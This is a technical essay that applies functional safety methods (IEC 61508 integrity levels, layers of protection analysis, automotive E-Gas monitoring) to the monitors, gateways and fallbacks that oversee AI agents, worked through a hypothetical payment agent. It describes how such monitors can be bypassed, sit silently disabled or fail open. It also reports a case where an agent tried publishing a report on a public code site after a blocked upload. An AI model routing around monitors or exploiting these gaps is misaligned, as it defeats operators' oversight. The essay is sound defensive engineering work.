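# Integrity requirements for the monitoring layer in AI agent deployments

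## The monitor, the fallback and how functional safety measures them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out with tools that run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. The model can choose badly, and text it reads during the task, such as a web page or an invoice, can contain instructions that steer it. Operators therefore place a monitor between the model's choice and its effect. The monitor examines the agent's actions and can block them or raise an alarm. It may be another model, a set of fixed rules or a person. The fallback takes over when the monitor intervenes or fails. It may stop the agent, undo its last step, let it continue with fewer permissions or hand the case to a person.

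Chemical plants and railways have long relied on protection of this kind. For example, a sensor reads the pressure in a vessel, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts if the pressure exceeds it. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets how reliable such protection must be and has methods for showing that it is. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998; the current edition dates from 2010. That edition was not written for language models, and some of its methods fit them badly. But the owner of an agent also has to decide how far to rely on a protective system whose value shows only on the few occasions when something goes wrong, and the standard addresses that problem.

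### The parts of a deployment

OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs its coding agent, Codex, internally. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. A proxy allows traffic to expected destinations, blocks some others and holds requests to unfamiliar domains for approval. Rules that match the opening words of shell commands let the agent view a proposed code change without approval, but block certain dangerous commands or hold them for approval. The agent must ask before acting outside the sandbox. A second model receives the planned action with its recent context and can approve it in place of the user if the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised the action.

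A monitor's verdict takes effect only through a gateway, the component that holds the action until the verdict arrives and then releases or refuses it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version for payments and insurance, in which the agent never holds the credentials for the target system. A connector holds them and can make the call only with a current permission from the controller.

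The gateway's position determines what the monitor can examine. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) lists four common places for it: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In the system Shaw studied, the wrapper can read a call's arguments but not its network destination, while the proxy can read the destination and the request body but has no definition of the tool behind the request.

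Each of these positions depends on the agent being unable to bypass it. An agent that can write and run code may call a service directly or start a process outside the gateway's reach, so *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats interception as "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its reviewing model, states a related limit. The reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it never receives actions that the sandbox already permits.

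In auto mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, also sorts actions before its monitor runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run immediately, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions first go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

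When Claude Code blocks an action, its fallback first gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action, or ends the process if there is no user interface. The switching logic is the set of rules for when control passes from the agent to the fallback and back. The monitor, fallback, switching logic and gateway together make up the monitoring layer.

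Codex can also export a log of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the proxy's decisions. When security software on a laptop raises an alert about an action that has already happened, a separate AI agent at OpenAI reads the log and passes its analysis to the security team.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent designs by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists much the same parts: sandboxed tools, runtime safeguards with hooks for undoing an action, ways for a person to take over, and audit logs. It is much harder to learn how well these parts work in commercial products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. The companies may hold some of the missing evidence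 internally, but customers cannot use it in their calculations.

### Before the effect and after it

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might read invoices, match them to orders and propose payments. To prevent harmful payments, such as one to a forger's account or a second payment of the same invoice, the owner needs a check before the bank receives the payment instruction. Reading the log afterwards supports audit and escalation, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out, but it cannot prevent a payment. Log review is the only option for a company that uses another firm's agent and receives its logs but cannot intercept its actions.

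*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) sets four conditions for a strong candidate for interception: the event is observable before it happens, the rule for judging it is definite enough, the business can tolerate the intervention, and a later review would come too late. A payment to an account that differs from the one on file for the supplier meets all four. A slow drift of orders towards one overpriced supplier fails the first, because no single payment reveals it, so the log is the right tool for detecting it. Interception and logging also work together. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out in favour of interception that a gateway can record each decision, whether it allows or blocks the action.

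Repair is a middle option between preventing an action and only detecting it. Bhadane and colleagues have the operator register each type of action as reversible, compensable (a second action can make up for the first) or irreversible, and they require more certainty before an irreversible one. Anthropic reasons similarly about edits in the project folder, which pass without a classifier call because version control keeps them open to review.

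A check made before an action can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent approves an insurance claim at $4,800, just below the $5,000 at which senior review is required. Before the money is paid, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The earlier approval is no longer valid, so the controller has to check again at the moment of payment. The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases, 15 of which contained an approval that later events invalidated. Their controller held 14 of the affected actions before they took effect and compensated for the one that had already gone through. The scripts fixed both the rules and the order of events, so the result shows that the mechanism works as specified but does not give a success rate for real operations.

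### The vocabulary of functional safety

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. For the payment agent, the hazard is its access to the company's bank account. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A safety function is a defined task that a protective system must perform to prevent a specific harm, such as "hold every payment whose destination is not the supplier's registered account". A demand is an occasion when the function is needed. For a monitor, a demand occurs each time the agent proposes a harmful action. The monitor also examines the thousands of harmless payments between one harmful payment and the next, but these are not demands.

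A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing the harm in question. For example, a payment waiting in a queue is in a safe state. A payment that has been sent but can still be recalled by the bank is in a recoverable state, and the fallback can bring it to a safe state if it acts soon enough.

Engineers usually divide a safety function into an input element, a logic unit and a final element, such as the sensor, controller and valve on a pressure vessel. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows how this structure changes when a trained model performs the safety function. A supervising component compares the model's outputs with a safe range, and a switch can pass control to a simpler backup system or to a person. In an agent deployment, the monitor is the supervising component, the gateway and switching logic are the switch, and the fallback is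 the backup.

Failures are either random or systematic. A random failure has a physical cause such as wear or radiation, and engineers can estimate its rate by observing many identical parts. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design, specification or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions arise. If a monitor has never learned to recognise a certain style of forged invoice, it may miss every invoice of that style, and an identical second monitor would miss the same ones.

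*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues from this distinction that techniques built on random hardware failures do not suit AI models. Software failures are systematic, and a failure rate borrowed from hardware practice does not reveal the design flaws behind them. This argument rules out treating a model's miss rate like a valve's wear rate, but a tester can still present a monitor with a sample of harmful actions and count the misses. The resulting rate holds only for demands that resemble the sample, and an adversary who changes method can quickly make it obsolete.

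Two measures express how reliable a safety function is. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that the function fails when needed, so a PFD of 0.005 means one failure in 200 demands on average. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. According to Lundteigen, PFD applies when demands come less than once a year on average, and PFH applies when they come once a year or more, or when the function works continuously. The choice depends on demand frequency because a periodic test has a good chance of finding a hidden fault, such as a failed valve, before a rare demand occurs. When demands are frequent, the next one will probably reveal the fault before a test does.

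IEC 61508 divides both scales into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The bands are:

| SIL | PFD (less than one demand a year) | PFH (one demand a year or more, or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The hourly rate for SIL 1 in the right-hand column corresponds to one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 114 years of operation, and each higher level multiplies those times by ten. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it. A SIL always applies to a particular safety function, not to a piece of equipment as such.

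A SIL also imposes requirements on development. At every level, engineers must document each step of the design and follow set rules for development and testing. The thoroughness required for both is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. From SIL 3 upwards, the standard also highly recommends systematic or automated checks of the error-prone parts of a programming language, and a team that leaves out a highly recommended measure has to explain why. Lundteigen explains that these rules are needed because PFD and PFH do not capture every type of failure, and disciplined work is the main defence against systematic failures. A measured miss rate below 1 in 100 is therefore not enough to show that the monitor meets SIL 2. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition of the standard.

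### The payment agent in numbers

The payment agent and its figures are hypothetical. The agent proposes 200,000 payments a year, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, so the monitoring layer faces 20 demands a year. The owner tolerates one executed harmful payment in 100 years.

A real owner would have to estimate the harmful share, which would change over time. A better model might halve it, and a forger who learned what the agent accepts might multiply it. With 20 demands a year, the layer falls under high demand, so PFH is the formal measure. But the share per demand is a more natural measure for a monitor that misses a fixed share of harmful actions. A layer that fails on a share *p* of demands fails 20*p* times a year, or 20*p*/8,760 times an hour. The owner can find the largest acceptable *p* by dividing the tolerated yearly frequency of failures by the number of demands a year, as a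 chemical plant does for its emergency shutdown.

### How the layer fails, and what it costs when it works

The most obvious failure is a miss, where the monitor checks a harmful payment and lets it through. Developers can measure the miss rate on test cases, and Anthropic has published miss rates for Claude Code.

A monitor can also be out of service without anyone noticing. Shaw ran 1,360 generated test cases and the existing test suite through the four interception points of Oathpost, a control system that Shaw designed. For five of the generated cases, all with one unusual kind of input, one interception point never consulted the component that applies the policy, although both the policy and the component were correct. Under the default fail-open setting, which lets an action proceed when no decision is available, the only trace was a rise in a counter. Under the fail-closed setting,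 which refuses the action instead, the call did not run, but no record of a decision remained. Shaw tested only one system, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are, but it shows that testing the monitor alone can miss them.

At 20 demands a year, a harmful payment arrives every 18 days on average. An unnoticed 18-day outage would therefore be expected to let one through, which is the owner's whole allowance for a century, however well the monitor works when it is running. Industrial practice has two defences. The first is the proof test, a periodic test that reveals hidden failures and so limits how long an outage can last. The second applies when operators know that a function is out of service, in which case they must put another measure in its place and keep watch over it. Claude Code has a counterpart to the second defence, in that Anthropic has a session start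 with manual approval if the automatic monitor is not available to it. Counterparts to the proof test are scarcer. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that many agent interfaces show users that a sandbox exists, but not whether it is healthy, for example whether anything has leaked from it.

The fallback can also fail. The monitor may catch the forged invoice and the gateway may hold it, but the payment still goes through if the human review queue releases payments automatically after 48 hours and nobody checks it over a long weekend, or if the reviewer approves it out of habit. Because a fallback runs rarely, such a fault can stay hidden as long as a dead monitor can. When the fallback is "find a safer route", the agent that proposed the harmful action also chooses the alternative. Anthropic reports a case in which an upload to an internal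 drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked that attempt, but if it had been down, this kind of fallback would not have caught the mistake.

Any one of these three failures is enough to let the harm through, so the layer's chance of failing on a demand can be as high as the sum of their chances. If the fallback is poor, that chance stays high even with an excellent monitor.

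An owner could try to reduce misses by making the monitor stricter, but it would then produce more false blocks, which are harmless actions that the monitor stops. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower second stage cut this to 0.4% but missed more harmful ones. These rates are for coding, but they give a sense of scale. Applied to the payment agent's 199,980 harmless payments, they give about 17,000 false blocks a year with the first stage alone and about 800 with both stages, compared with 20 payments that should be blocked.

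The fallback determines how much disruption each false block causes. In Claude Code, the agent usually tries another way. When a supplier's payment is blocked, the supplier has to wait until someone opens the invoice, compares the accounts and releases the money. People also stop reading cases after a long run of harmless ones. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's figures, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Too many interruptions can therefore make human reviewers less careful and lead people to remove the monitor.

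Whether the owner of the payment agent can limit harmful payments to one in a century depends on three questions. The first is how reliable each part of the layer must be. The second is whether the parts fail together, so that a second monitor or a human reviewer misses the same forged invoice as the first monitor. The third is whether control passes to the fallback while the payment can still be stopped or recovered.

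## How a chemical plant sets the target for its emergency shutdown

Chemical plants usually decide how reliable an emergency shutdown must be with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst estimates how often something starts a given type of accident, reduces that frequency by the share each existing safeguard stops, and compares the result with the frequency the company tolerates. The shutdown system must be reliable enough to make up the difference. Several companies developed the method separately in the 1990s, and a textbook brought it into general use after 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some companies needed it as a defence against early standards that would have set a minimum safety integrity level (SIL) for each type of accident, with little regard for the protection already in place. Bridges and Dowell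 were the textbook's principal authors.

### A vessel that can overpressure

*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through the example of a vessel that can overfill with liquid hydrocarbon. Once the vessel is full, the pressure can burst it, and the escaping liquid can catch fire and kill a worker. The company tolerates one such accident in a million years, or 10⁻⁶ a year. The shutdown function is a trip that opens a vent valve when the pressure gets too high, and the analyst has to work out how low its probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be.

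The vessel can overfill if its level controller fails, which the analysis estimates happens once in ten years. It can also overfill if an operator makes a mistake while controlling the level by hand during start-up. There are two start-ups a year, each with an assumed error probability of 0.1, which gives 0.2 mistakes a year.

| | Level controller fails | Operator error at start-up |
|---|---|---|
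| Frequency per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High-level alarm with operator response | no credit | 0.1 |
| Pressure controller | no credit | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents per year without the trip | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The bottom row is the product of the figures above it. In the first column, the alarm gets no credit because it takes its reading from the level controller that has just failed, and the pressure controller gets none because it runs in the same control system. Without the trip, the two causes together would lead to 0.00012 fatal accidents a year. The trip may therefore fail on at most 0.000001 / 0.00012 = 0.0083 of demands, which is in the SIL 2 band.

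This result depends heavily on choices made before the calculation. If the company tolerated 10⁻⁵ a year, the trip would need to meet only SIL 1, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.083. If the analyst took no credit for the hours when nobody is near the vessel, the required probability would be about 0.001, on the edge of SIL 3. Beedle compared a strict application of the rules with assumptions that may be more realistic, and the calculated accident frequencies differed by a factor of 4,000. The analysis still helped the team find the source of the risk. A smaller impeller in the feed pump would keep the pressure too low to burst the vessel, so the plant would not need the SIL 2 trip.

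### When a safeguard earns credit

After an overfilled petrol tank exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a group of British regulators and companies, wrote guidance on using LOPA for such tanks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) requires every credited layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

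An effective layer detects the dangerous condition, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm with its own sensor does not qualify by itself, because something still has to stop the flow. Likewise, a monitor that flags a forged invoice counts only if a gateway or a person holds the payment.

An independent layer shares no component with the event that starts the accident or with another credited layer. Where some sharing is unavoidable, the guidance calls for a more detailed analysis of how each part can fail. Under this rule, an instruction that tells an agent to check its own payments is not an independent layer, because it depends on the same model that proposed the harmful payment, just as the alarm on Beedle's vessel depends on the failed level controller.

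A layer is auditable if its owner can show that it still works. The owner needs to know how its performance could degrade, what to check and how often, and needs to keep records. Bridges and colleagues report that sites often take a reliability figure from a handbook without confirming that it holds for their own equipment. Published figures can vary widely. For a relief valve, a page from the original textbook, hosted by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives a screening value of 0.01 and a range of 0.1 to 0.00001 from literature and industry.

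The PFD credited to a layer also has to account for everything that can disable the layer. Several companies found PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02 for their relief valves. But the manual valves beside them, which maintenance staff close to isolate the equipment, had been left shut by mistake with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag certifying that they were open. A later LOPA handbook therefore allowed such a relief valve a PFD of only 0.1 until the site had either proved a lower error rate or installed something more reliable than tags. An agent monitor can similarly be disabled or bypassed, for example by a debugging switch that someone forgot to reset or a second set of bank credentials that avoids the gateway. A miss rate measured on the classifier alone does not include these failures.

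Two limits apply however good the equipment looks. The first is on the ordinary control system, which runs the process and has not been built to a safety standard. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the process industry's version of IEC 61508, limited the risk reduction credited to this system as a protection layer to a factor of less than ten, which means a PFD no better than about 0.1. An analyst also may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The safety consultancy Kenexis describes the same limit of ten in its podcast on the standard, along with a limit of two control-system items in any one scenario.

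The second ceiling applies to human responses. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows an alarm with a human response a PFD of 0.1 at best, and a worse figure if the operator is under time pressure. To claim a lower PFD, a team has to formally assess the whole function, including the chance of error in noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, and planning and carrying out a response. Even then, the guidance rules out SIL 2 or higher for any function that includes an operator's response. Beedle finds a human error probability much below 0.01 difficult to defend, even with specialist techniques.

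Another rule lets an analyst credit each work group only once in a scenario. If the accounts team both maintains the list of supplier accounts and reviews suspicious payments, the owner of the payment agent may count only one of those activities. Bridges and colleagues add that a human layer deserves no credit unless the company tests how people respond to critical alarms, and that most companies they deal with have no programme for doing so.

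### The payment agent's allocation

The payment agent proposes 20 harmful payments a year, and its owner tolerates 0.01 a year going through. If there is no other layer, the monitoring layer can fail on at most 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005 of demands, or one in 2,000, which is in the SIL 3 band.

Other layers reduce what the monitor has to achieve:

| Other protection | Harmful payments left per year | Largest acceptable PFD | Band |
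|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| One ordinary check or human review, at 0.1 | 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| An independent layer that stops 99% | 0.2 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |

The last row makes the task far easier, because one failure in 20 demands is a realistic target for a monitor, while one in 2,000 is hard to reach and harder to demonstrate. The IEC accepts building a strong function from weaker ones. For example, a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system can together meet a SIL 3 need. But the division by 100 is valid only if the other layer still stops 99% of the payments that the monitor misses.

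The bank's check also has to catch 99% of every kind of harmful payment. Suppose the bank refuses any payment to an account missing from a register that a separate team maintains. That stops a payment to a forger's new account but not a second payment of a genuine invoice, because the supplier's account is on the register. If five of the 20 harmful payments were duplicates, the check would miss all five, and the monitor would need a PFD of about 0.002 even if the check caught 99% of the rest. The owner should therefore give each cause its own column, as Beedle did. A simple search for repeated invoice numbers might be a better second layer for duplicates.

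The owner could also let the agent choose only among registered accounts, which would be an equivalent of the smaller pump impeller. An invoice with a forged account number would then no longer lead to a demand. The forger would first have to get the account registered, so the people or software responsible for the register would need their own analysis.

### Why the same target can be SIL 3 or SIL 1

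A monitor that examines 200,000 payments a year operates in high-demand mode, so its formal measure is PFH. Running all the time does not put it in continuous mode. The testing company Intertek (2026) gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which senses the air constantly but may never face a demand. For the payment monitor, the owner's tolerance of 0.01 a year, divided by 8,760 hours, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is in the SIL 1 band, although the PFD calculation led to SIL 3.

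Process engineers have the same difficulty. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) points out that IEC 61511 permits either PFD or PFH in high demand and gives no guidance on choosing between them. One example is a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare, with an automatic valve that must open at high pressure. The valve's function needs a PFD of 0.005 at two demands a year and 0.0005 at 20, the same figures as for the payment agent. The required PFH does not change with the demand rate. The choice of measure also affects the design, because IEC 61511 requires a SIL 3 function, but not a SIL 1 function, to keep working after one hardware fault.

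For a valve, the more lenient result is usually the right one. A stuck valve stays stuck until someone repairs it. The next demand causes an accident, which reveals the fault, and the plant repairs the valve before restarting. Accidents therefore cannot outnumber valve failures, however many demands there are. Bridges and colleagues illustrate this with a safeguard that has a PFD of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. Multiplying demands by PFD gives 0.1 accidents a year, but that PFD implies a failure rate of only 2 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.02 a year, which is the correct accident frequency.

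This reasoning does not carry over to a classifier, which can miss one forged invoice and catch the next without anything having broken. If it misses 1% of harmful payments, 20 demands a year produce 0.2 executed harmful payments. The valve formula would give 0.02, a tenfold underestimate. A burst vessel is also obvious, whereas the company may learn of a harmful payment the classifier missed only when the real supplier asks for its money, and by then other forged invoices may have gone through.

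The owner therefore needs a limit on the chance of failure per demand, whichever SIL table applies. The combined chance of misses, outages and fallback failures must not exceed 0.0005 per demand without another layer, or 0.05 with the 99% layer. At 20 demands a year, 0.0005 per demand equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, so the SIL 1 label doesn't make the required miss rate easier to reach. It only lowers the standard's requirements for design and development, which would be a poor reason to choose it.

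### Outages that nobody notices

One part of the monitoring layer does behave like the stuck valve. A configuration change, an expired key or a failed connection can disable the monitor, and it stays disabled until someone notices. For this kind of fault the proof-test formula works well:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the number of hidden failures a year and T is the time between tests in years. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. Multiplying that half-interval by the number of failures a year gives the fraction of the year the monitor is down. If harmful payments arrive independently of the outages, this fraction is also the chance that the monitor is down when one arrives. The formula assumes that λT is much smaller than one and that the owner holds payments as soon as a test fails.

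Suppose something silently disables the payment monitor once a year.

| Test interval | PFD from outages alone | Harmful payments let through per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.0096 | 0.19 |
| Daily | 0.0014 | 0.027 |
| Hourly | 0.00006 | 0.001 |

Weekly tests leave a PFD of about 0.01. That is a fifth of the budget if the owner has the 99% layer, but about twenty times the budget without it. Daily tests reduce the PFD to about 0.0014, which is still nearly three times the budget for a monitor working alone. Such a monitor would need a test roughly every nine hours to keep outages within 0.0005, and that would leave none of the budget for misses.

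Frequent testing also resolves part of the dispute over which SIL table applies. In its podcast, Kenexis calls the threshold of one demand a year technically wrong and argues that the demand mode should depend on how often the safeguard is tested. Bridges and colleagues apply such a rule and class a safeguard as high demand if demands come more than twice as often as tests. Under that rule, the payment monitor, with 52 tests and 20 demands a year, would count as low demand, and the PFD table would apply.

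In a plant, there is a practical limit to how often equipment can be tested. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that the flare valve's function, which faces 20 demands a year, would need a test every 244 hours, or about 36 tests a year. A tolerance ten times stricter would require 359 a year. They consider such schedules unrealistic because the tests disrupt operations and wear out the equipment. Testing a monitor's classifier with a forged invoice does not wear it out, so hourly tests are feasible.

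A useful test sends a known harmful payment through the live monitor and gateway, with a dummy account or a simulated bank at the far end so that no money can move. Testing a copy of the monitor in a separate environment would show that the model still detects the payment, but not that the live monitor is switched on. The test also has to cover every route the agent can pay through, because a gap can affect a single route, as it did in Shaw's experiment. An hourly test with the same ten forged invoices finds outages but doesn't measure the miss rate, since a monitor can detect those ten and miss a new style of forgery.

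Normal operation can supply further tests. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to real demands as tests, in addition to the regular ones. On Beedle's vessel, operators might use the pressure controller every six weeks to vent the vessel, and they would then discover a failure under safe conditions. The payment monitor's false blocks can also serve as tests. At the two-stage rate borrowed from Claude Code, the monitor would produce about 800 false blocks a year, or more than two a day. If they arrived at random, only about one three-day period in 700 would have none, so a longer gap is a good reason to check the monitor.

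When a test finds that a monitor with no backup has failed, the IEC rule requires the operator to bring the process to a safe state, or to repair the fault while other measures provide at least the same risk reduction. Holding every payment in the queue meets the first option. Having a clerk approve payments by hand probably fails the second, because a human check with a failure probability of 0.1 cannot replace a monitor with a target of 0.0005.

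### Monitors that act after the payment

Some monitors only limit the damage. For example, a reviewer might read the log an hour after a payment and ask the bank to recall it. Functional safety calls this mitigation. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that LOPA handles mitigation badly because it assumes a single outcome that each layer either prevents or fails to prevent. Mitigation leads to a range of outcomes, and the functions involved often share equipment.

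Jahanian's alternative starts from the accident and works forward. The analyst lists the subsystems that respond to it and considers every combination of working and failed ones. Each combination determines which functions succeed, and therefore how severe the outcome is. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all combinations that lead to the same severity and compares the total with the frequency the operator tolerates for that severity. If any total is too high, the analyst lowers the PFD of the function under study and repeats the calculation.

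The worked example is a fire in a road tunnel that has 0.7 fires a year and ten subsystems, with 1,024 possible combinations of states. If the automatic smoke extraction function has a PFD of 0.1, catastrophic outcomes would occur 0.024 times a year, which exceeds the limit of 0.001. A PFD of 0.004 reduces that frequency to 0.000975 and puts every category within its limit, so the function needs SIL 2. The paper later gives a PFD of 0.0021 for the same case, which is also in the SIL 2 band.

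For the payment agent, this means that recalling a payment does not help meet the existing target, because the owner's limit counts executed harmful payments and a recalled payment was still executed. To give the log reviewer any credit, the owner would have to add limits by severity, such as one for payments the company recovers and a stricter one for permanent losses.

Jahanian also keeps PFD separate from effectiveness. A fire crew may be on duty and properly equipped but arrive too late to save the next fuel tank. Similarly, if the bank can return only half of the payments reported within an hour, a reviewer who never misses a bad payment still only halves the losses. The benefit also depends on the type of harm. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of the wall around a storage tank, which may keep spilled petrol out of the ground but does not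 prevent a vapour cloud. Recalling a payment may recover the money, but not any confidential details the agent sent with it.

### When nobody knows the demand rate

All of these figures depend on an assumed 20 harmful payments a year, and nobody knows the true number. A plant can draw on decades of records for its level controllers, but an agent's rate of harmful payments can change overnight with a new model.

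With ten times as many demands, or 200 a year, the acceptable PFD would fall to 0.00005, which is in the SIL 4 band. IEC advises plants that arrive at SIL 4 to change the process or add layers instead of building such a function. With the 99% layer in place, the monitor would need a PFD of 0.005, or SIL 2. The hourly target would stay at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but this does not protect against the error, because a classifier with a fixed miss rate lets through ten times as many harmful payments when ten times as many arrive.

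Industrial inputs are also less certain than decades of records suggest. Bridges and colleagues put the usual uncertainty of each LOPA input at a factor of ten in either direction, and add that the errors may not cancel out because the same management maintains all the layers. As a warning, they report that nuclear licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, while the actual rate has been closer to one per thousand. A required PFD of 0.0005 is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and an owner who designs for exactly 20 demands has no margin.

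The owner can still set an upper limit on the rate. IEC 61511 requires the safety specification to state the assumed sources of demand and their rate, so staff can check these assumptions against later observations. For a first estimate, staff could check a random sample of the agent's proposals before the monitor filters them. If they find no harmful payments among 3,000, the owner can be 95% confident that the share is below one in 1,000, or 200 a year. That supports designing for ten times the expected rate, provided that staff can recognise a harmful payment and conditions stay the same. Each new model needs a new sample, which the owner can take by running the model on recent invoices with the bank disconnected.

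After release, the owner can count the blocked payments that turn out to be harmful. At a rate of 20 a year, the average is five a quarter, and chance alone would produce 11 or more in only about one quarter in 70. If the true rate rose to 200 a year, the count would reach 11 in about three weeks, and the owner could restrict the agent while recalculating the target. The count would miss a rise in forgeries that the monitor cannot recognise, because it includes only payments the monitor blocks. Continued random checks of released payments would find some of these forgeries, but rare events take a long time to appear in small samples.

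Permissions can cap the number of harmful actions open to an agent, however its model behaves. Suppose suppliers change their bank details 200 times a year, and the gateway allows only one payment to a changed account until the supplier confirms by telephone, on a number already on file, that the money arrived. Even if every change were a forgery, at most 200 of the agent's proposed transfers to forged accounts would pass the gateway each year. Duplicate payments would need a separate limit, such as one payment per invoice number.

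## How car engine control separates the monitor from the function it watches

A rule that limits an agent to one payment per invoice number protects the company only if the agent cannot change or avoid the rule. Car makers met a similar problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with software. The engine control program grows with each new feature, and an error in it can make the car accelerate by itself. Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their monitoring systems, found them nearly the same and turned them into a shared standard, the E-Gas monitoring concept. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's commentary on the standard, explains that suppliers and other car makers can use it without legal or patent concerns.

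### Three levels

Level 1 is the engine control program. It reads the accelerator pedal, takes requests from systems such as traction control, and computes the torque, or turning force, that the engine should produce. Level 2 checks the result. *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle* (Bederna, 2005), a patent of the car supplier Bosch, describes this check as a comparison between a permissible value and the actual one. Level 2's program can be much smaller than Level 1's because it needs only an upper limit on torque based on the pedal position, rather than the right torque for every driving condition.

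Level 2 also needs its own measurements. If both levels relied on one faulty pedal sensor, level 2 would permit the torque that level 1 wrongly requested. Bederna points out that separate measurements require twice as many sensors, and that in practice level 2 has to work with few signals.

In this design, levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor, and a fault in the processor can corrupt both. Level 3 therefore uses a separate chip to check the processor by sending it questions with known answers. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020), a study of electric cars for the US road safety regulator, describes this check. Each question imitates a driving situation, and the processor has to return the correct answer within a set time. If it doesn't, the chip can cut the power to the throttle independently of the processor. A plain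 "still running" signal would be a weaker check, because a processor can keep sending one while its calculations are wrong.

The chip also has to be checked. *Monitoring concept in a control device*, a patent for vehicle control units, adds a second unit to the monitoring module to monitor the module itself. *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units* (Bauer, 2003) uses the question-and-answer exchange between control units that monitor each other. The E-Gas guidelines also require the shut-off paths to be tested in every driving cycle, the period from starting the engine to stopping it. These outer checks can be simple because they do not depend on how an engine works. dSPACE, a maker of automotive development systems, describes its level 3 functions as less specific to the application than those of the levels below.

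### One fault from start to safe state

Suppose a driver takes their foot off the accelerator, but a software error in level 1 keeps the requested torque at 200 newton metres. Level 2 reads the pedal through its own signal and calculates that the engine may produce at most 30 newton metres. The actual torque is far above that limit, so the comparison fails.

One failed comparison may be due to a brief electrical disturbance. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to the standard, explains that the system first treats a defect as assumed and confirms it only after it has lasted for a set time or number of events. Engineers can define a mild reaction for an assumed defect and a stronger one for a confirmed one.

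The time available for this is the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it can cause if nothing intervenes. Becker and colleagues leave most of these intervals open because they depend on the vehicle, but they report that some companies allow 200 milliseconds to reach a safe state after the controller loses control of the torque command. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time. The design has to satisfy

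nT + R ≤ F

where n is the number of failed comparisons needed to confirm a defect, T is the time between comparisons, R is the time needed to reach the safe state and F is the fault-tolerant time interval. If level 2 compares every 40 milliseconds and the throttle needs 80 to close, three comparisons use up all 200. A fourth would make false alarms rarer, but the total would rise to 240 milliseconds, which is too late.

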